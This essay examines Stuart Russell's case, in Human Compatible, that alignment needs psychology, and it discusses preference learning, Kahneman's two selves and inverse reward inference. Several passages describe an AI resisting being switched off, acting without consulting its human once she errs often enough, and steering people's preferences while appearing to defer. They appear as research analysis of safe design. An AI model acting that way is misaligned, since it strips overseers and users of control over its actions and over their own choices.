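# Stuart Russell on why AI alignment needs psychology and behavioral economics

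## Russell's argument that machines must understand imperfect people

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard university textbook on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He spent most of his career trying to make AI systems more capable. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019 that around 2013 he came to think the whole field had set up its problem the wrong way. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes a different way to set it up, meant to get AI systems to do what people actually want, which researchers call the alignment problem. Most of the book is about machines, but in Chapter 9, "Complications: Us", Russell turns to people and argues that AI researchers will need help from the fields that study them.

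### The three principles

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run (p. 172). He objects that people are bad at writing objectives down. In his cartoon example, a household robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge might cook the cat, because it has data on the cat's nutritional value but none on its sentimental value (p. 180). When a machine is weak, its owner notices the mistake and resets it. But a highly capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent the reset, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off.

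In place of the standard model Russell offers three principles (p. 173). He means them as a guide for researchers, and not as laws for the machine to consult:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about, however far in the future. If you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead from now on in enough detail to amount to living it, your preference would be the life you picked. Russell wants machines to predict which life each individual would choose, and does not want to install one approved set of values in them. The machine should learn people's preferences without adopting them. If it watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's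 university education, it should learn that he badly wants them educated, and then look for a way to help that harms nobody (p. 179).

The third principle connects preferences, which machines cannot observe, to observable choices. A preference that made no difference to any choice, real or hypothetical, would hardly count as a preference (p. 177). But Russell immediately adds that the connection is loose, because human imperfection can keep people from choosing what they prefer. This brings psychology into his argument two chapters before he calls for it by name.

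### Learning from behaviour

The technique behind the third principle is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each state or outcome is for the agent, and the algorithm looks for behaviour that scores well. In 1997 Russell was talking to two colleagues, Michael Dickinson, who studied the wing motions of fruit flies, and Bob Full, who ran cockroaches on a treadmill. They hoped to train a simulated insect to move like a real one but didn't know what reward to give it. Walking to the supermarket one day, Russell noticed how the slope and the earthquake-damaged paving altered his gait. He realised that they already had the insects' behaviour and needed an algorithm to work out the reward from it (p. 191).

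In Bayesian terms, the observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function R and revises it as behaviour comes in:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last term is what the observer believed beforehand. The middle term is the probability that someone with reward function R would behave like this, and nobody can estimate it without some theory of how people act. Russell's own toy example shows this, perhaps unintentionally. Harriet, a human, accepts the window seat that the airline gives her and never opens the seat map. Robbie, a robot, raises its estimate of the probability that she either likes windows or does not care. But this inference depends on the guesses that she noticed which seat she had and that she was not in a hurry (p. 192). If either guess is wrong, her behavior provides little evidence about her preferences.

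### Why an uncertain machine asks first

Russell's case that such a machine would be safe rests on the second principle, which he illustrates with a small game (pp. 196–200). Robbie must decide whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, all values equally likely, so the average is +10. Dropping the plan is worth 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and wait, leaving Harriet free to switch Robbie off. There is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she likes it and lets it go ahead, for an average value of +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18, compared with +10 for booking at once.

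Russell proves the same result in general. Unless the machine is certain that its next action is what Harriet would do, it does better by letting her decide. All of the gain comes from information that she has and the machine lacks, so a machine already sure of her preferences would gain nothing by letting her decide.

This assumes that Harriet knows what is good for her and presses the right button. When Russell relaxes the assumption, the machine defers less. A self-driving car, for example, should not let a naughty two-year-old shut it down on the freeway (p. 200). Russell doesn't say how much human error justifies ignoring people, but his hotel numbers imply a threshold. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong call with probability e, whatever the stakes. Blocking good plans then lowers the expected value of waiting by 18e, and letting through bad ones lowers it by another 8e. Waiting is now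 worth 18 − 26e, so once e passes about 0.31, Robbie does better to book the hotel without asking. A machine will therefore defer too little if it overestimates human error and too much if it underestimates it. Even the off-switch, the part of the proposal that looks most like pure mathematics, depends on how often people make mistakes, which researchers have to measure.

### What the real human race adds

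Russell concedes at the start of Chapter 9 that there would be little to worry about if the world held only one perfectly rational Harriet and one helpful Robbie (p. 211). But there are a great many people, whom he describes as "irrational", "inconsistent", "unstable" and "evolving", among other things. Social scientists deal with these problems daily, so he would add "ideas from psychology, economics, political theory, and moral philosophy" to AI and form them into a structure strong enough to withstand the strain of increasingly intelligent machines. In 2019, he thought this work had barely started.

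Russell is setting a research agenda and asking for ideas. He does not advise students to take up psychology or tell AI companies whom to hire. He comes closest to such advice in the Future of Life Institute interview, where the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that the problem requires economists, sociologists and moral philosophers to join in. Russell called Perry's summary "basically right" and explained what the fields have to offer. He also names economics as a whole. Behavioural economics, the branch that studies how real choices depart from those of an ideally rational chooser, comes into the chapter mainly through Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished the self that lives through an experience from the self that remembers it.

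About half of the chapter concerns trade-offs among many people. Russell worries more about conflicts between people than about differences in taste, since machines could keep a separate model for each of eight billion individuals. A robot loyal only to its owner might delay a stranger's plane to rescue the owner's anniversary dinner, while a robot that weighed everyone equally might leave its hungry owner to help people in Somalia who need it more. To avoid both failures, he works through the utilitarian literature on whether anyone can compare one person's happiness with another's, how to judge policies that change the number of people who will ever live, and whether a machine should ignore preferences that come from sadism or envy. Political theory and moral philosophy are most relevant to these trade-offs, but machines would need psychology even if Harriet were the only person on Earth.

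### "Stupid, Emotional Humans"

That is the title of the part of chapter 9 on the single person (pp. 232–235), and Russell quickly adds that it refers to everybody. He first argues that a perfectly rational agent would choose, from all the future lives open to it, the one with the best expected outcome, but a human lifetime involves about twenty trillion choices of motor control. To show how hopeless it is to choose a life this way, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest machine of the day, listing every possible sequence of English words. In a year it would reach only sequences eleven words long. Nobody has any idea what a rationally chosen life would look like, so people will often act against their own preferences simply because they cannot work out what would serve them.

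Russell's example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. The sensible conclusion is that he wanted to win but could not find the right move. A robot can reach this conclusion only if it knows something about the thinking that produced the move (p. 233).

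The example is a little convenient because everyone knows that Go professionals play to win, so an observer only has to infer the player's limits. In most of life an observer is unsure of both a person's preferences and their limits, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

People not only miscalculate but also never consider most of their options. Russell compares a person's activities to nested subroutines in a computer program. Halfway through typing a sentence, he can choose how to finish it, but it does not occur to him to stop and take an online rap course, or to burn the house down and claim the insurance. Some of the options he ignores might be better than continuing to type. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he called this failure to consider other options people's biggest departure from rationality.

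This is a problem for a machine that learns from choices, since a person who passes over an option may never have considered it. If Harriet was packing while she checked in, her failure to open the seat map is weak evidence of whether she prefers a window or an aisle. The machine has to know what she is in the middle of doing, what near-term goal that serves, and how the goal relates to what she wants in the long run. This leads Russell to ask a much broader question, which is what all the things are that people do, alone and together, in different cultures (p. 234). The question seems closer to anthropology than to laboratory psychology. Russell expects no final answer, because people keep inventing new activities, but he thinks a partial one would be useful.

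Emotion can also make people act in ways that don't reflect their preferences. Harriet, angry and frustrated, slaps her stubborn ten-year-old, Alice, and may regret it immediately. Robbie should attribute the slap to anger and a lapse of self-control, and should not infer that Harriet enjoys hurting children. Russell adds that this holds typically but "not in all cases". Some parents are cruel, and to tell them apart from parents like Harriet, Robbie needs a model of what triggers an emotional state, how it develops and how it affects a person's actions.

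Emotional behaviour can still reveal what people want, so discarding it as noise would be a mistake. If Harriet loses her temper because Alice will not do her homework, the anger is good evidence of how much she wants Alice to do well at school and have a better chance in life than she had (p. 235). Russell also holds that feelings such as love and gratitude partly make up our preferences.

### The research problem

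Russell uses these cases to set a problem for researchers in AI, cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience (p. 233). They are to learn enough about human cognition for machines to "reverse-engineer" behaviour and find the preferences beneath it, "to the extent that they exist". He thinks this is possible because people already do some of it when they pick up their values from those around them. But people can use their own minds as models of other people's. A child watching its mother can reason that it would do the same if it wanted a certain thing. Machines could not do this in 2019, and Russell thought it unlikely that they would soon have a complete model of human cognition either. This part of the argument is now dated, because language models that learn from human writing imitate people far better than any system did then. However, a good imitation of someone's choices does not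 by itself show which of them were mistakes.

Russell's practical advice is more modest than the talk of reverse-engineering suggests. Researchers should study the main ways people depart from rationality and how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows those departures. In an endnote, he adds that they don't need a detailed account of neurons, only a "software"-level model of how explicit and implicit preferences generate behaviour, one that includes what scientists know about the brain's reward system (p. 320). For emotions, he would accept rudimentary models that avoid the worst errors.

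In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell explained why the human sciences become "absolutely central". A machine that learns from behaviour needs some connection between what people do and what they prefer. If people were perfectly rational, mathematics would supply that connection and AI researchers could leave psychology alone. Because they are not, someone has to find out what their limitations are and how these lead to bad decisions, which he called a matter of "empirical psychology". He mentioned short-sightedness, weakness of will and loss of temper, as well as limits on what people can calculate.

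Besides its theory, economics offers a method for learning what people prefer, which is to give them choices, such as one between a ham and cheese pizza and a bubblegum and pineapple pizza, and see what they pick. In *Human Compatible*, Russell points out that this method usually handles single choices between things whose value is obvious at once, and that there is no obvious way to extend it to whole future lives (p. 190).

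He has repeated the argument since, with some changes of emphasis. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses chess instead of Go as his example and insists more strongly that the machine must take account of people's "actual cognitive mechanisms". He now presents the nested commitments as a consequence of limited computing power, and does not discuss emotion separately. In another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which is undated but cites work from 2020, Russell restates the three principles and mentions imperfect rationality only as something the mathematical framework can accommodate. The open problems he stresses there are how to decide for many people at once and what to do when a person's preferences change. The 2023 reissue of Russell's *Human Compatible* keeps chapter 9's title and page numbers and covers later developments in an afterword, so he seems to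 have left the original argument largely unchanged.

Russell has grown more worried about changing preferences. If experience shifts a person's preferences, he asks, should the machine try to help the person who exists in 2022, the one who will exist in 2035, or some average of the two?

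## Whether people have settled preferences to learn

When Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, he assumes that each has a definite set of preferences. He is less sure of this in *Human Compatible*. He says people obviously have preferences in one sense, since they would rather avoid extinction or life in a human battery farm. But things become "much murkier" when he asks how they would like their lives to go in detail (p. 235). People may not know what they want, and what they want may change. Russell also takes from Kahneman the stranger possibility that one person has two conflicting sets of preferences at the same time.

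### The two selves

Kahneman distinguishes the experiencing self, which feels each moment as it happens, from the remembering self, which judges past experiences from memory and makes the next choice. Russell introduces the distinction through Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century economist who imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously measure a person's pleasure (p. 238). Hedonic utilitarians hold that the value of any experience, from eating an ice cream to living a whole life, is the sum of these momentary readings. If people remembered their experiences as sums, the two selves would always agree.

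Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that people often don't have settled preferences. They asked 32 male students at the University of California to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each student held his other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 while the researchers slowly warmed the water to about 15°C. The last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but most students found them less painful. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. When they then had to choose one to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one, even though the short one would have caused them less pain.

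Russell calls this the "great majority" of subjects (p. 239), which is a little strong. During the trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Average discomfort was about 8.4 at 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 in the long trial's extra half minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split 6 to 5 in favour of the short one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial was not causing the effect.

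Kahneman's explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge a remembered experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and give its duration little weight. If we take the score at 60 seconds as the worst moment, the short trial's peak and end are both about 8.4, so their average is too. The long trial has nearly the same peak but ends at about 5.7, so its average is 7.0. For someone who felt no relief, the two trials have about the same average, which fits the even split. Most of the students could tell which trial had been longer but didn't use this when they chose, though one was heard to mutter, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

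The rule has held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found that people's later judgment of an experience correlated strongly with its peak and end (r = 0.58, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Duration had almost no effect. But the average of an experience predicted people's judgments about as well as its peak and end did. The evidence that people neglect duration therefore looks solid. It is less clear that they rely on the peak and end in particular, since someone who judged experiences by their average would neglect duration too.

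### Was it a mistake?

Kahneman and colleagues say that it was. They appeal to temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. The students violated this principle, and nothing they said suggested that the long trial had an advantage that made up for the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after the first 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. They didn't test this, but they are probably right.

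Yet Kahneman did not think that only the experiencing self should count. Russell quotes him as saying that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want (p. 239). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Kahneman* episode, Kahneman said this conflict had driven him out of happiness research. His intuition was that the experiencing self was the real one, but people told him they would choose a different holiday if they knew that a drug would erase their memory of it and their photos would be destroyed. They wanted memories and a good story about their lives, and he could not see how to build a theory of happiness that ignored this.

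Russell is more willing to side with the remembering self. If Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret hedonimeter scores added up in its favour. He points out that mathematical models originally summed rewards over time for convenience, and that the later justifications depend on technical assumptions that may be false (p. 240). Suppose that Harriet can have either of two sequences of momentary pleasure:

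- [10, 10, 10, 10, 10], which sums to 50
- [0, 0, 40, 0, 0], which sums to 40

She may just prefer the second. Perhaps she cares about the best moment and not the total, which would violate no mathematical law.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must judge an experience by summing its moments, but it doesn't quite answer the cold-water experiment. Neither of Harriet's sequences is the other with something added, so she can choose the high peak without violating temporal monotonicity. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat summing as one way of judging episodes that obeys this principle, and a person could reject summing and still accept the principle. To defend the students, Russell would have to say that someone can reasonably prefer an experience that contains all the pain of another plus more. He probably would, but that preference is harder to accept than Harriet's.

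The difference matters for machines because standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning look for rewards that add up over time. These algorithms can account for Harriet's preference if they give extra weight to intense pleasure. If each moment is worth the square of its pleasure, for instance, the steady sequence scores 500 and the one with the peak scores 1,600. No such adjustment can account for the cold-water choices, because as long as every second counts as even slightly bad, 90 seconds must score worse than 60. A machine that took the students' choices at face value could explain them only by inferring that the students enjoyed the last half minute.

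Russell's better argument is that the remembering self may be judging an experience by its effect on the rest of life. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can sustain someone through years of drudgery, and the remembering self is presumably the better judge of what will stay in memory (p. 240). Kahneman and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their students' choices and rejected it. They concluded that the students simply disliked one memory less than the other and trusted it, and had not agreed to suffer for the sake of a nicer memory. Part of their evidence is that no student mentioned such a reason. This is weak evidence, since Kahneman himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the reasons people give for their beliefs usually have little to do with why they hold them. Still, a slightly better memory of a tub of cold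 water seems unlikely to comfort a student in later life.

Suppose Robbie has watched Harriet go through both trials and choose the long one, and must now prepare the next session. If she made a mistake, Robbie should offer her the short trial, or at least point out that the long one is the short one plus another half minute of discomfort. If she prefers unpleasant things to end gently, Robbie should give her the long trial without objecting. If she values having a less painful memory, Robbie has to work out how useful that memory will be to her. It may hardly matter after a laboratory experiment but matter a good deal after a medical procedure she will need again, because a patient who remembers less pain may be more willing to come back.

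Robbie could try to find out by offering Harriet the towel. If she takes it, she no longer prefers the longer trial once she sees clearly what it involves. But that isn't conclusive, because someone whose hand hurts may judge poorly what she will later be glad she did.

Doctors face a real version of this problem. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes, in which the length of the procedure made no significant difference to how bad patients later said it had been. A doctor could therefore leave patients with a better memory by adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it beforehand, yet most of those who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues did not say which preference the doctor should respect, and the philosopher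 John Broome (1996) examined the question as a moral problem in *More pain or less?*. A machine that cares for patients would have to answer this question, and it could not do so by collecting more data about their choices.

### Not knowing and changing

Russell finds it easier to deal with people who don't yet know what they want. Some people think the durian fruit has the best flavour in the world, and others compare it to "sewage, stale vomit, skunk spray and used surgical swabs". Russell had deliberately not tried it before *Human Compatible* came out, so he did not know which group he belonged to (p. 236). There was a fact about whether he would like it, and he could learn more by tasting the fruit or comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it, but not by thinking harder. In other cases, people have all the evidence but the calculation is too hard, as when Russell can't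 tell which of two Go positions he would rather play.

Most important decisions involve both problems, along with ordinary uncertainty about the world. When a careers adviser asks Alice to choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, she may not know how she feels about coal dust, how she would make the best of either job, or whether the local mine will stay open. Russell concludes that such a choice is only indirect evidence of her preferences because the options are so incompletely described, so he defines preferences over whole future lives.

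None of this is a serious problem for his proposal. Some algorithms already allow for a person and a machine to learn about the person's preferences at the same time. Robbie might even predict Harriet's taste better than she can, if her genes show that she is almost certain to hate durian. Harriet can also be wrong about what she likes. If she has always avoided durian but loves it when someone slips a piece into her fruit salad, her avoidance was evidence of a prejudice rather than her taste. In all these cases, Russell thinks Harriet has a preference she can discover, and he calls this discovery preference update.

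Preference change, by contrast, happens when a person comes to want something else for reasons other than better evidence about what she already wanted. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery (p. 242). He sees two problems with preference change. Somebody has to decide whether Harriet's earlier or later preferences should count, and the change is hard to justify rationally. If she prefers A to B, she has little apparent reason to choose an experience that she knows will make her prefer B, because it will lead her to choose what she currently doesn't want.

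When someone's preferences change, whether to follow the earlier or the later ones seems to depend on how they changed, and not just when. In the legend of the Sirens, Ulysses wants to hear their song without following it to his death, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he begs for later. His earlier preferences seem to have the better claim, because the later ones come from enchantment. But people who become seriously ill often change their minds about medical treatment, and it would be harsh to hold them to what they said when they were healthy, because their new preferences come from experience of the illness.

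Any useful robot will change people's experiences and so, to some extent, their preferences. It may also have an incentive to change them on purpose, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Russell thinks social media algorithms have already done this to get more clicks (p. 243).

Russell has doubts about nudges as a model for machines that would influence people for their own good (p. 244). In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose changing how options are presented to people, for example so that they save more for retirement, without forbidding or taxing anything. If the new behaviour continues after the nudge is removed, something in the person has changed, possibly their preferences. Whoever designs the nudge must also have already decided what makes a life "better". Russell would rather have machines that show people the long-term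 consequences of their decisions and leave the choice of goals to them.

Russell tentatively suggests that machines learn which *processes* of preference change people accept (p. 243). Harriet might think that travel, a good intellectual community or some time alone would improve her preferences, without knowing how they would change. Russell compares this to running an experiment. He focuses on processes because wanting a particular change often means already having the new preference. If Harriet says that she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

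I suspect few people would object to the travel, but Russell admits some would deny it is neutral. A strict religious community may have a fair idea of how a year abroad will change its teenagers' preferences. There is also a regress, since a machine that can change Harriet's preferences can presumably also change her views about which processes are acceptable.

Russell returned to the subject with Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan and Anca Dragan in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They model people whose reward functions change over time, partly because of what the machine does. If designers assume that the reward function is fixed, they may unintentionally reward a machine for influencing people in ways they would not want. Allowing for change is difficult too. Suppose Harriet rates an evening with friends at 10 and an evening of online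 videos at 4, but after a month of videos would rate the videos at 20. The machine should get her hooked if it goes by her future scores, but not if it goes by her present ones. Yet a machine that always deferred to present preferences would also have protected the Romans' taste for gladiator fights. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the machine too averse to risk.

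In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want to make influence over preferences the central problem. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values, which can conflict. On their view, alignment means governing how a machine affects these preferences over time, so that the changes remain coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Their proposal is more specific than Russell's, but it is open to his objection to nudges, because someone has to decide what counts as coherent or manipulative.

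### Whether anything lies underneath

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often form their preferences when asked about them. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If asking helps to form a preference, there may have been no preference beforehand for a machine to learn.

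Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made this point against behavioural economists in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). In their view, many of these economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and hope to recover the agent's preferences by removing the errors. The three critics reply that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Someone might take cake when a cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there, without holding a false belief or reasoning badly on either day. Both choices may therefore remain after every error is corrected, and we would have no way to tell which one reflected the person's true preference.

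The possibility that people lack settled preferences is a serious objection to Russell, who hopes to learn people's preferences by reverse-engineering their behaviour. Even his gentle alternative to nudging is meant to align people's decisions with their "underlying preferences".

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They say that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes can't weigh those values on one scale, so a person may have no ranking of two options. They think an AI assistant should instead follow standards for being a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They present this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. The assistant would still have to learn preferences, since it can't book a hotel well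 without finding out what the guest wants.

Russell and eleven co-authors raise similar doubts in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). The paper has a short section on the quirks of human judgment. For example, people can become indecisive when researchers ask them how to allocate kidneys. Conitzer and colleagues ask, without answering, whether designers should correct for such effects, whether the "true" values that the correction is meant to recover exist, and whether someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. Anyone who "corrected" the students' choices in the cold-water experiment would be overruling 22 of the 32.

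Russell's definition answers part of the objection, because he never claimed that a choice between cake and fruit is itself a preference. Someone who takes whatever is at the front of the counter may still firmly prefer a future without diabetes, and a machine could learn a lot by concentrating on preferences of that kind.

But this definition leaves the choice to the remembering self, because anyone who has seen Russell's two films must compare them from memory. The cold-water students came about as close as anyone can to meeting his test, since they lived through both options in full before choosing, and Kahneman still thinks they chose wrongly. Russell could insist on a viewer with perfect recall, but that viewer might not want what the actual person wants.

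He also says the answer depends on "who you are now" (p. 237) and that every experience modifies a person's preferences (p. 241). A film detailed enough to amount to living a life would be an enormous experience, so by the end of the one about coal mining, Alice might have a miner's preferences.

Russell expects a clear preference to emerge "in many cases", which leaves room for cases where none does. Most plausibly, people have a partial ranking of future lives. The ranking is firm about extinction and battery farms but has gaps around questions such as whether to be a librarian or a coal miner. A machine should not treat those gaps as preferences it has yet to discover.

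Whether people have settled preferences affects the argument that an uncertain machine will safely ask first. In the hotel game, Robbie gains by waiting because Harriet already knows whether she would like the hotel. If she has no preference until Robbie asks, his description of the hotel may create one, and he can steer her while appearing to defer. Russell's three principles forbid this only if Harriet has a settled preference against being steered, whereas the standards of a good assistant could forbid it directly.

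## Whether preferences can be inferred from irrational behaviour

Even if Harriet has settled preferences, at least about what matters most to her, Robbie still has to infer them from her behaviour, and some of that behaviour is mistaken. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the strongest case that behaviour alone can never reveal a person's preferences.

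### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R says how good each outcome is for her, and her planner p turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and blind spots. Her behaviour, meaning everything she would do in every situation, is then

behaviour = p(R)

A machine can observe only the left-hand side and has to find both p and R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. It could be 3 if the other is 4, or −3 if the other is −4.

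The minus signs cancel for people too. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p always picks the best option, −p always picks the worst. So a Harriet who loves window seats and chooses well will sit in the same place as a Harriet who hates them and always chooses what she hates. Watching her on more flights won't help, because both Harriets would make the same choice every time. The problem remains even when the observer knows what she would do in situations that never arise, which Armstrong and Mindermann allow.

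Other strange explanations fit equally well. Harriet may want nothing at all and have a planner that produces her behaviour whatever her reward function is. Or she may want to do exactly what she does at each moment, in which case she never makes mistakes. Every reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. So whatever a machine does for her, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst one available.

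Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function barely lengthens the program, since it takes only a couple of minus signs. The strange explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Harriet's behaviour, and these contain very little else.

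A sensible explanation would also have to say which of a person's actions were mistakes, and how large those mistakes were. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Working out how much a shopper really values chocolate requires details like these. If such details make sensible explanations longer, a machine that looks for the simplest explanation will choose a strange one instead.

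Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the strange ones. They argue that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so any particular judgment of irrationality must add information that the behaviour lacks. That seems plausible, but the proof alone is enough to rule out simplicity as a method for inferring preferences. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation, such as beliefs about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational.

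### Kasparov and the lump of coal

Lucas Perry put Armstrong's claim to Russell in the Future of Life Institute interview. Russell agreed that people are irrational but denied that this makes it impossible to learn their preferences. His example was Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who looked delighted when he won and miserable when he lost. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but his decision-making was so reversed that he kept playing the best moves he could find. His displays of emotion would have to be reversed as well. Russell noted that philosophers already knew this puzzle from Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation.

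Russell objects that such an explanation empties the word "preference" of meaning. If a chess player resigns whenever he can deliver checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that he really wants to win. Similarly, if someone keeps choosing a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be "daft" to say that they prefer the coal but are too stupid to take it. Russell therefore assumes that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which he calls "minimal rationality". An observer can then work from the obvious cases to the harder ones.

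This doesn't refute the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine needs an assumption about how people plan, and minimal rationality is one. They also anticipate Russell's point that people infer each other's preferences all the time. They argue that people must already share normative assumptions to do this. Russell said that he and Armstrong did not "radically disagree" and that the difference was perhaps "a matter of emphasis", which seems right. If Russell is correct about what the word "preference" means, his assumption is much less arbitrary than the theorem might suggest.

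But minimal rationality rules out less than Russell implies. It excludes a Kasparov who wants to lose, but not a Harriet who has never made a mistake, since someone who always does what she wants will also make the obvious choices. To conclude that Lee Sedol's losing move at Go was an error, an observer must also assume that he wanted the same thing in that difficult position as in easy ones. That assumption is reasonable for board games but harder to apply to Alice's choice between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, because there may be no easy version of that choice to start from. People also regret some obvious choices, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights another cigarette.

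Psychology could help by giving the machine evidence about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could see which calculation she had made could tell the two motives apart. This supports Russell's hope for a "software"-level model of the mind, although the observer would still have to decide which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented the man.

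### How a machine becomes certain of the wrong thing

The most common way to turn minimal rationality into mathematics is the noisy-rationality model, which assumes that people usually choose what they prefer and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost them. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

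Russell shows how this can go wrong in a note to chapter 8 of *Human Compatible* (p. 317). A paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to Harriet, and the robot is sure the paperclip is worth at least 25¢. She repeatedly refuses to trade one staple for four paperclips. The table shows what a refusal means at three possible values of a paperclip. Its last column gives the chance that she refuses if β is 4 per dollar, a figure chosen here for illustration.

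| Value of a paperclip | Four paperclips | One staple | Effect of refusing | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12¢ | 48¢ | 88¢ | gains 40¢ | 83% |
| 25¢ | $1.00 | 75¢ | loses 25¢ | 27% |
| 30¢ | $1.20 | 70¢ | loses 50¢ | 12% |

At every value the robot considers possible, refusing is a mistake, and the mistake is smallest at 25¢. Each refusal therefore makes the robot more confident in 25¢. Ten refusals multiply its odds of 25¢ against 30¢ by about 3,400. Eventually it becomes certain of 25¢, even if the true value is 12¢ and Harriet was right to refuse every time.

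This certainty is dangerous because a robot that is sure the trade is worth 25¢ to Harriet has nothing to gain by asking her. It may make the trade for her and actually leave her 40¢ worse off. The robot could have noticed that something was wrong, since she would refuse such a trade ten times in a row only about twice in a million times. But ordinary Bayesian updating only compares the explanations on the robot's list, and doesn't reveal that all of them are bad.

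### Modelling the mistakes

A machine may infer preferences better if it models particular biases instead of treating every mistake as noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this with false beliefs and with hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing the future that can make people abandon their own plans. In a simple version, a reward d days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + d. So $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 now, while $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23. A person who plans to wait for the $110 will therefore change her mind on day 30 and take the $100.

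Evans and colleagues applied this to a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. If she doesn't foresee her own weakness, she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. If she does foresee it, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. They gave their program three of her trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Their model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the cafe, because her long route there made sense as a way to avoid temptation.

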